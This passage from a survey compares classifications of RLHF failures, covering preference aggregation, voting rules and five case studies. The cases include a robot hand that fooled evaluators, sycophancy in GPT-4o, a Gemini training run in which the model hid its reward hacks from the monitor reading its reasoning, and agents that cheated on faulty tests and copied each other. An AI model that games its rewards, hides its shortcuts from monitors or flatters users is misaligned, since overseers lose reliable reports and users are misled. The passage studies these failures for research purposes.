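Poisoned data fits the scheme awkwardly for another reason. If a malicious rater trains a model to give harmful answers after a trigger phrase, the model receives a high proxy reward for those answers, so by the formal definition it has hacked its reward. But the model has learned exactly what the rater meant to teach and has not found a loophole. The rater is exploiting the training process, and the remedy is to check raters and their labels. The survey mentions poisoning only in passing, for AI judges and for reward models that score images, while the catalogue by training stage gives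 it its own entry.

Careless labels and mode collapse under correct scores don't fit any level either, although both can make a chatbot worse. The proxy gap also assumes a single true reward to compare the proxy with. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, $r^\star$ has no single value for either kind of answer, and a model that always writes short answers isn't exploiting anything.

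## Dividing the problems by assumptions about human preferences

Several critics trace the main problems of RLHF to what developers assume about human preferences before training begins. This classification covers problems that would remain even if every step of training worked as intended. For example, when raters disagree about how long a chatbot's answers should be, many users will get answers they don't want, even with careful labeling, an accurate reward model and flawless optimization.

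The critics wrote separately, but one can sort their objections by which of four assumptions they reject: that a reward can measure preferences, that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences, that raters' judgements of individual answers capture values such as harmlessness, and that one score can represent many people.

### Treating preferences as measurable rewards

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the first assumption to 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic* advised readers to consider both how good an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a numerical utility. Reinforcement learning took much of its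 mathematics from control theory, in which engineers can write what they want as a formula, such as one for minimizing energy use. RLHF kept the optimization methods but replaced the formula with a model of what people prefer.

The paper distinguishes assumptions, which academic fields state openly, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them. Its four assumptions are that preferences exist, that people can quantify all of them, that more reward means better behavior, and that reward maximization has an optimal solution. The table lists the six presumptions.

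| Presumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Finite data are enough to find the best solution in a complex environment | A controller can minimize energy use, but a model of human preferences has no such clear optimum |
| Changes in preferences do not undermine the reward | Raters' preferences may shift while they label many examples in a row |
| Pairwise comparisons are a suitable basis for human values | The labels usually omit how much better the chosen answer was |
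| One model can represent many users | Averaging can erase minority views |
| The only preferences in the model come from the collected data | The reward model starts out as a language model with its own biases |
| Training extracts preferences uniformly | A comparison about healthcare may count no more than one about food |

Not all of these concern people. The fifth, for example, resembles an entry on pretrained models that the catalogue by training stage lists under the policy. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also offer a history and a set of research questions, not measurements. Their history shows which ideas RLHF inherited, but an idea from control theory may still work well enough for language.

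### Whether preferences are the right goal

The second assumption would be doubtful even if measurement were perfect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term "preferentist" for an approach that combines four theses:

- People approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
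- An AI system aligned with one person maximizes the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people maximizes the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, they argue that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between two careers may consider neither better. A reward function could represent this as a tie, but then a slightly higher salary in one career should make the person prefer it, and often it doesn't. The person's preferences are incomplete, and a reward function cannot represent that because it assigns a single number to each option.

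The second thesis addresses how to pursue preferences but leaves open which preferences are acceptable. It can also create bad incentives, because a system that maximizes its total reward across many requests can increase that total by steering users toward requests that are easy to satisfy. Standard RLHF for chatbots scores each answer separately, so this danger applies mainly to systems trained over long interactions.

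The third thesis is hard to apply when preferences change. People adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an AI system could itself change what a user wants. Acting on better-informed preferences helps when someone has only learned new facts, but it does not settle which preferences count when their values have changed.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers a mathematical defense of the fourth thesis. If people share the same beliefs, they and the AI system all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the system respects every unanimous preference, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the utilities in the theorem describe each person's own welfare, while raters usually judge something narrower, such as how well an answer follows instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which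 most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Those answers would be evidence that users would enjoy the model, but not that it should write the stories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to describe RLHF as aligning models with preferences. In practice, raters compare answers against criteria such as helpfulness, and their choices are evidence about those criteria. The paper would make this explicit by training a chatbot to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate. Developers could do much of this with existing methods, so the proposal changes the instructions and who writes them more than it changes the algorithm. The paper covers many topics, keeps its arguments deliberately brief, and does not present any of them as decisive.

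Two years later, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same critique. It argues that current methods still treat preferences and the values behind them as uniform and unchanging, even in frameworks meant to accommodate many points of view.

### Leaving "helpful, harmless, honest" to the raters

If raters are applying criteria, someone has to define them. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) examines the three words in its title, which many developers use as criteria. The researchers who proposed these words chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable", and warned that they were somewhat subjective. In a 2022 paper on training an assistant with RLHF, researchers then mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. When two crowdworkers disagreed, they may have had different values or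 just interpreted the same word differently.

Annotators judged harmlessness by choosing the less harmful of two answers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this tolerates harm as long as the alternative is worse. The mathematics of reward models supports a version of their objection, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. A pair of dangerous answers and a pair of safe ones can therefore produce the same label and the same gap in scores. Developers could fix this particular problem by also asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable.

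A broader objection, and a harder one to meet, is that raters judge isolated examples, while many harms depend on how people and institutions use a system. For instance, a rater can check that one reference letter is polite but cannot see whether thousands of letters describe women less favorably than men. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved language models but argue that it is insufficient for safety without wider changes to institutions and processes. Developers can accept this conclusion while continuing to use RLHF.

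### Three voting rules and three winners

Even with clear criteria and sincere raters, developers must combine conflicting judgements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, when deciding who should give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. For example, a company might select raters the way some governments select members of citizens' assemblies, so that the raters represent the people its system affects.

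No method of combining rankings is neutral. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options using only people's preferences between those two, it must follow a single person's ranking regardless of what everyone else wants.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the choice with 23 voters, who could equally be raters ranking three answers (relabeled here as X, Y and Z).

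| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head results. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the rule drops the narrowest result (X over Y) and Y wins.

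RLHF already uses one of these rules. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can score every answer separately. A reward model fitted to these 23 raters' comparisons would score Z highest, although 13 of them prefer Y to Z.

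The known weaknesses of the Borda count therefore carry over to RLHF. Raters can gain by lying. If two of the nine who like Y best claimed to prefer X to Z, Z would drop to 23 points and Y would win. Adding duplicate answers can also change the winner, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the comparisons include a paraphrase of Y, and raters choose between the two versions at random. Y now wins 35.5 of its 69 comparisons on average and Z wins 35, so Y comes out ahead even though nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so developers can unintentionally change the outcome by sampling answers differently.

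Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, which produces a three-way tie in this example.

Conitzer and colleagues expect more principled methods to be fairer, to win broader acceptance and to give more accurate answers to factual questions. The subtitle of *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* names two challenges, epistemic justification and political legitimacy. A good voting procedure may help with legitimacy, but it does not guarantee good values, because a majority can be wrong.

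### When a minority cares much more

Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, one evaluator overlooked the merit of option B in 60% of cases. Suppose instead that many raters judge correctly but want different things. Option A is worth 1 to everyone, while option B is worth 10 to 40% of raters and 0 to the rest. B has a mean value of 4, compared with 1 for A, but 60% of comparisons favor A.

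As before, the fitted reward gap is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in favor of A. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the best policy with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1$ writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred A, and the mean value of the policy's answers falls from 2.5 to about 1.05.

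The comparisons would be identical if B were worth only 2 to the minority, in which case A would have the higher mean. No reward model could distinguish these two situations from the comparisons alone. The comparisons also match those in the original example, where a more careful evaluator would have fixed the problem. Here nobody has overlooked anything, so more careful evaluators would make the same choices.

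Whether the result is a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. Adding up values assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Someone who cared most that everyone got something would also choose A, since B is worthless to 60% of raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it. A student's income is an example of hidden context, the paper's term for information that affects the feedback but is not available to the reward model.

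Hidden context can also be a rater's identity, a momentary lapse or the instructions a rater received. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of instructions with a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on prompts designed to jailbreak a chatbot.

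| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, used cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models estimate a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. This alone did not help, but judging answers by the bottom 1% of their range cut the preference for harmful answers by more than half. The experiment tested only reward models, so the benefit to a finished chatbot is inferred.

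This kind of caution suits jailbreaks, where safety is one of the conflicting criteria. It would not help the minority in the example with A and B. The lowest value in B's range is 0 and the lowest in A's is 1, so a cautious reward model would favor A even more strongly. The method also cannot distinguish a careless label from a real difference in values, because both widen the range.

### Training with raters who disagree

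Halpern and colleagues survey methods that try to preserve disagreement. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy whose answers do best in comparisons against those of the strongest rival policy, without reducing preferences to a single score. When majority preferences form a cycle, as they do for X, Y and Z, the policy mixes several answers instead of always giving the same one.

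Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose that each rater $i$ assigns every answer $y$ a value $r_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(r_i(y) - r_i(y')))$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. When $\eta$ is large, a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty can choose an answer whose mean value is at least about $\eta$ times lower than the best answer's. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a factor better than about $\eta/2$, and Nash learning achieves that factor.

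However, it would not lead the model to write option B, because with only two options and a 60% majority for A, the unpenalized Nash policy always writes A. A better way of counting votes cannot reveal how much people care, but richer feedback might. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish people who are all indifferent from people with strong and evenly divided preferences, but Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

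Other methods train several reward models, one for each group of raters, or adapt a shared model to each user. If a chatbot could give B to the people who want it and A to everyone else, the mean value would be 4.6, higher than with either option alone. This works well for matters of taste, such as answer length. It is less suitable when one user's request could harm someone else. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization can reinforce what users already believe.

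### Where the other classifications put disagreement

Casper and colleagues list disagreement among people under the reward model, but they also call it a limit of AI alignment itself, which suggests that it does not belong to any stage of RLHF. They say current techniques treat it as noise, so the majority wins. Their original example with A and B belongs under human feedback. The adapted version would move to the reward model because the 60% and the 40% are now different people, even though the labels and the fitted reward are the same.

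None of Lambert and Calandra's three links covers disagreement among raters. They come closest in their closing remark about the lack of a formal objective for preferences. All three links can look sound when raters disagree, as they can when raters like flattery, because evaluators who are divided in the same way as the raters will also prefer A by 60 to 40.

Classifying problems by type of failure or by what the model exploits requires stating what the developers wanted. A policy that writes A has hacked its reward if they wanted the answer with the highest mean value, but has succeeded if they wanted the answer most people prefer. Developers who have not chosen a rule for combining preferences therefore cannot say whether a failure has occurred or what type it is.

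### What an imperfect target can still do

Engineers can reply, as Lambert and Calandra do, that an imperfect target can still be useful. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, even though no one had settled what a preference is.

Some of the critics' own work supports this reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single reward reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people can usually weigh cost against comfort or correctness against length. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks answers by their mean value if opinions vary around the mean independently and in the same way for every answer. B violates this condition because people disagree about it much more than about A. Raters probably want much the same thing from an answer about fixing a program, so the choice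 of voting rule will seldom matter there.

The reply is weaker when success is measured with the same kind of comparison used in training. In the example with A and B, raters would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original policy's about 55% of the time, counting identical answers as ties. A developer would record an improvement even though the mean value had fallen by more than half. To notice the loss, the developer would have to ask how much each answer mattered to people, or report results separately for different groups.

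Sorting problems by assumptions about preferences also hides technical faults that would remain if everyone agreed. The gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments acted as a single rater with fixed preferences, and policies still overoptimized the proxy reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can favor one answer even though every rater prefers another. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others better can reverse the unanimous pair. A company whose chatbot pads its answers could recruit a representative panel of raters and still have a reward model that gives too much credit for length.

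## Five failures placed in each classification

Different classifications can give the same failure different diagnoses, and sometimes conflicting repairs. Five documented failures show how much the diagnoses differ. The oldest involves a simulated robot in 2017, and the newest, from November 2026, involves teams of coding agents that nobody was training at the time. Some of the placements come from the people who devised the classifications, and the rest are inferred from the classifications' definitions.

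### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Casper and colleagues use a robotic hand to illustrate what happens when raters see too little. They credit the example to a 2020 work by Krakovna and colleagues, but OpenAI first reported it in *Learning from human preferences* (2017). That report describes an algorithm, developed with DeepMind, that learned simulated tasks from people's choices between pairs of video clips. The algorithm fitted a reward function to the choices, trained an agent on it, and showed people the new pairs it was least certain about. It often worked well. One agent learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

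Another agent was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happened. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The formula for fitting rewards shows why the lines helped. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, people choose each about half the time, and the fitted difference in reward is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The agent then has no reason to prefer the real grasp, so it learns the easier movement. More comparisons from the same camera would not change this. If the lines let people pick out the real grasp in 90% of comparisons (an invented figure), the difference becomes $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$.

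Casper and colleagues classify the robot hand failure as a problem with human feedback. They call it tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy observes, which is close to what OpenAI did. They add that raters who lack time or attention may still miss information they are shown. The failure would also fit their entry on models that mislead raters, a problem they call fundamental. OpenAI's 2017 post supports both classifications, since it describes policies that "trick the evaluators" and then reports a simple fix.

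When problems are classified by type of failure, the hand is a case of reward hacking. Ji and colleagues describe it as tricking evaluators, which also fits their definition of reward hacking. Under Google DeepMind's safety plan, the response would be better oversight. "Tricking" may imply intent, however, and trial and error alone could have produced the hand's behavior.

Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" among environment-level exploits, alongside rewriting tests and tampering with rewards. The phrase describes what the hand did, but the category is meant for policies that alter the medium through which people observe them, and the hand blocked the view without moving the camera or editing the video. The same survey places a similar failure, the 3D generator judged only on flat images, at the evaluator level. The choice of level affects the repair. Classifying the hand's failure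 at the evaluator level would lead a team to give the evaluator a better view. A team that took the environment label literally might instead protect the camera from interference, which would not have helped.

Lambert and Calandra's three links look sound in this case if the final evaluators use the same camera as the raters. A second camera or a touch sensor would reveal a mismatch between the reward model and evaluation, so under this classification, evaluation should include a measurement that doesn't depend on the raters' view.

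The classification by assumptions about preferences is of little use here, because everyone involved wanted the same thing. A different voting rule or a separate reward model for each group of raters would not have changed the hand's position.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the incident gives the share of answers that were sycophantic.

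OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published three days later, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

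Changes that look harmless one at a time can have this result when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal deducts 2 points for a flattering answer and the thumbs data add 3. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, a flattering answer loses 1 point overall. At 35% it still loses 0.25 points, but at 50% it gains 0.5. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add 15 percentage points to the weight of the thumbs data would therefore both pass when tested separately, but together they would reward flattery.

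The checks before release mostly favored the update:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behavior |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

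OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Casper and colleagues list sycophancy in three places, but OpenAI's explanation best supports placing it under human feedback. In their 2023 entry on the trade-off between cost and quality, which they call fundamental, they warned that companies would save money by taking free data from product users, and that this data could be biased. Their usual remedy for biased raters is to select and train them better, which is hardly possible with hundreds of millions of users who click a button when they choose. OpenAI could instead give those clicks less weight, but none of the catalogue's 23 entries covers the weighting of several reward signals.

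Lambert and Calandra's definition fits this case well. OpenAI treated its offline evaluations as a proxy for the model's usefulness, and that assumption failed at the link between the policy and evaluation. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly used thumbs data, the same kind of signal the update had started to reward. The repair is to measure sycophancy separately, which OpenAI said it was adding to its release process. The company also committed to letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

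Classified by type of failure, the update counts as reward hacking, because the combined reward probably favored agreeable answers. This classification suggests correcting the reward but doesn't identify which part to correct.

Wang and colleagues put sycophancy at the feature level but expect simple penalties to remove only its stock phrases of agreement. The GPT-4o update encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, so a penalty on phrases such as "you're right" would have missed much of the harm.

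In the first of its accounts, OpenAI also questioned two assumptions about preferences. It blamed short-term feedback, rejecting the idea that satisfying a user's immediate preference is enough, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and planned to offer several personalities and seek broader, more democratic feedback. These changes could conflict, because someone who enjoys flattery might choose the most flattering personality, which might not serve their long-term interests.

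### Answers that lose their variety

Mode collapse is a pattern across many models, so it has no single date or failure rate. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's outputs. Related work found that language models expressed a narrower range of political views after RLHF. OpenAI also reported that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated, meaning its confidence in its answers matched their accuracy less closely.

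Casper and colleagues place mode collapse under the policy and call it tractable. They think part of the cause is the change of objective after pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning rewards it for giving high-scoring answers as often as possible. The resulting loss of variety is sometimes desirable. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes serves users better by always answering "probably" than by answering "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. But some goals, such as a balance of men and women across many stories, concern the whole set of answers. For those, Casper and colleagues recommend training the model toward a desired distribution.

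Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters, who tend to prefer typical text. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how such a taste would cause collapse. Suppose the reward model gives an answer its true reward $r(x,y)$ plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

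If the reference model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, a policy trained without the bonus keeps those proportions whatever the value of $\beta$. With the bonus and $\alpha = 0.5$, the trained policy produces the more typical joke 65% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 92% when $\beta = 0.1$.

Casper and colleagues' rule places this kind of collapse under human feedback, because it would disappear if raters ignored how familiar an answer was. Developers could instruct raters differently or subtract the familiarity bonus from the reward, as some already do for length. But the earlier example of two stories scored 2.0 and 1.9 also led to collapse, even though those scores were correct. Raters' taste and the training objective can both reduce variety, and fixing one does not fix the other. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers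 together with their probabilities, which requires no retraining.

The training algorithm can also contribute to mode collapse. Wang and colleagues describe research on RLVR in which reinforcing correct answers lowered the probability of every answer the model had not sampled, including reasonable alternatives. Penalizing wrong answers spread the freed probability over the alternatives and preserved more variety. Since a program gives the reward in RLVR, raters' taste cannot directly explain this effect. The finding supports classifying at least some mode collapse as a policy problem.

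The other classifications also place mode collapse according to its cause. When the scores are correct, mode collapse is neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralization. If the reward model overrates typical text, mode collapse is reward hacking, and typicality is a surface trait that a model can exploit at the feature level, like length. Wang and colleagues don't list mode collapse at any of their four levels, but they describe a version in DPO, in which probability concentrates on a few "safe" but unhelpful answers, as a way of hacking the objective.

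A test that scores answers one at a time cannot detect the loss of variety, so under Lambert and Calandra's account the loss becomes a mismatch between the policy and evaluation only once someone measures variety directly. The critics of preference assumptions can explain why the loss is easy to miss. Raters compare individual answers, but a user who wants ten different ideas has a preference about the set of ten, which those comparisons don't capture.

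### A model that mentioned its shortcuts less

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

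| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and their number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, much more than this 10% drop, perhaps because the model wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or because the measures count different things. Even at the end of training, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so it was still useful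 to a monitor.

In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although two runs are limited evidence. The size of the effect may also differ between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control may more easily leave something out.

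The catalogue by training stage has no entry for this mistake, but its rule would place the failure under the reward model, because a model would gain nothing by not mentioning its shortcuts if the reward detected every one in its solutions. The catalogue's remedy for the robot hand was to show raters more, which would be harmful here because the grader could already see reasoning that it should not have scored. A team that always showed evaluators everything would repeat Google's mistake, unless it kept the people or programs that monitor the reasoning separate from those that set the reward.

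Under Lambert and Calandra's definition, the penalty created a mismatch between the reward and the policy, because the model could avoid the penalty and still take shortcuts. The mismatch would extend to evaluation if a safety team also judged the model by its reasoning. That team would need to check the solutions directly.

This failure is reward hacking in the division by type. It also bears on the argument about outer and inner misalignment, because one of Shah's definitions of good feedback requires that it reward outputs written for the right reasons. The penalty was applied to the model's written reasoning, the closest available record of its reasons, and the model changed that reasoning more than its behavior. Developers may still be able to give feedback on a model's reasons, but they would need better access to them than written reasoning provides.

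Wang and colleagues list concealed errors at the evaluator level, which fits the unmentioned shortcuts. Their account of co-adaptation also predicts the result, which resembles Baker and colleagues' experiment, where models learned to hide their intentions from a monitor. The survey separates detection methods by whether training can act on them. Signals that affect training come under pressure to look good, unlike audits done afterward. The resulting fix is to keep written reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, which is Google's stated policy. This preserves the evidence of shortcuts, but developers still need another way to discourage them.

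This failure does not come from assumptions about preferences. Nobody disagreed about whether the model should take shortcuts, and better-chosen raters would not have corrected the mistake.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in agents whose weights did not change during the experiments. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

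Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

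Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat was only partly effective. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The table shows how several other changes affected gpt-5.6-luna. Conditions varied between experiments, so comparisons are useful only within each row.

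| Change | Cheating without the change | Cheating with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence that explains acceptance | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add an honest agent's note to the record | 96% | 93% |
| Add an honest agent's chat warning, with no labels in the record | 64% | 21% |

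The timing of a warning mattered. When the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

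The catalogue by training stage has no category for behavior that starts with other agents' messages after training has ended. Its closest entry is the policy that fails in deployment despite correct rewards, and the matching repair would be to train agents in teams where some members cheat. Vaid's results suggest that starting a new conversation would be an easier repair. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the difference disappeared, so much of the problem was in the agents' context, and changing the reward model would not fix that part.

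Lambert and Calandra's link between the policy and evaluation is a better fit, even though they had training pipelines in mind. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, then seen 94% in teams whose record included an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. The system that labeled submissions had a similar flaw, since it counted passing the visible tests as proof of good work. Vaid would accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

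Vaid calls the cheating reward hacking. But Wang and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking requires optimization, and these experiments involved none. The type of failure therefore depends on the models' earlier training. If that training rewarded code for passing tests by any means, the cheating may be a product of reward hacking. If the rewards were correct and the models learned to seek acceptance anyway, the cheating is goal misgeneralization. Vaid suggests that training on evaluators' preferences could make models responsive to a group's approval, but did not test this.

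The sentence telling agents how acceptance worked was enough to make many cheat. Reward-seeking could explain this result, which resembles those of experiments by Højmark and colleagues in which a model's behavior changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking explains less well why agents copied cheats that the record labeled as rejected. Those agents may simply have learned a method that passed the faulty test. One of Vaid's experiments with single agents supports this explanation. Showing them a working cheat with no named source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

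In Wang and colleagues' scheme, hard-coding a test's expected answer is an environment-level exploit, and hidden tests are a natural response. But that label covers only what each agent did to its own tests. It leaves out the shared record through which the cheat spread from one agent to the next. Developers can change that record without retraining any model.

The classification by assumptions about preferences adds nothing here, since the instructions clearly stated what the developers wanted. The agents were not expressing preferences to be combined, although an honest agent's warning can look like a minority view that a team has outvoted.

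### The five failures side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a placement that a classification's own authors made, either for the failure itself or for its general kind. The other placements follow from the classifications' definitions.

| Failure | Training stage | Mismatch between objectives | Type of failure | What the model exploits | Assumptions about preferences | Agreement or conflict |
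|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Human feedback* | Empty unless someone checks the grasp another way | Reward hacking* | Environment level* | Empty | Most agree that the reward was wrong, but they disagree on whether to help the raters or protect the camera |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Human feedback* and policy* | Policy and evaluation | Reward hacking | Feature level* | Immediate approval is enough; one default suits everyone | Most point to user feedback, but they suggest different repairs |
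| Mode collapse | Policy*, or human feedback if raters favor typical text | Empty unless tests measure variety | Empty, or reward hacking if raters favor typical text | Empty, or feature level if raters favor typical text | Judgements of single answers are enough | Three of the placements change with the cause |
| Unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run | Reward model | Reward model and policy | Reward hacking | Evaluator level* | Empty | Four agree that the reward was at fault, but the repair for the robot hand would make this failure worse |
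| Cheating between agents | Empty (the policy is closest) | Policy and evaluation | Depends on earlier training | Environment level | Empty | Two support better tests, and none covers the shared record |
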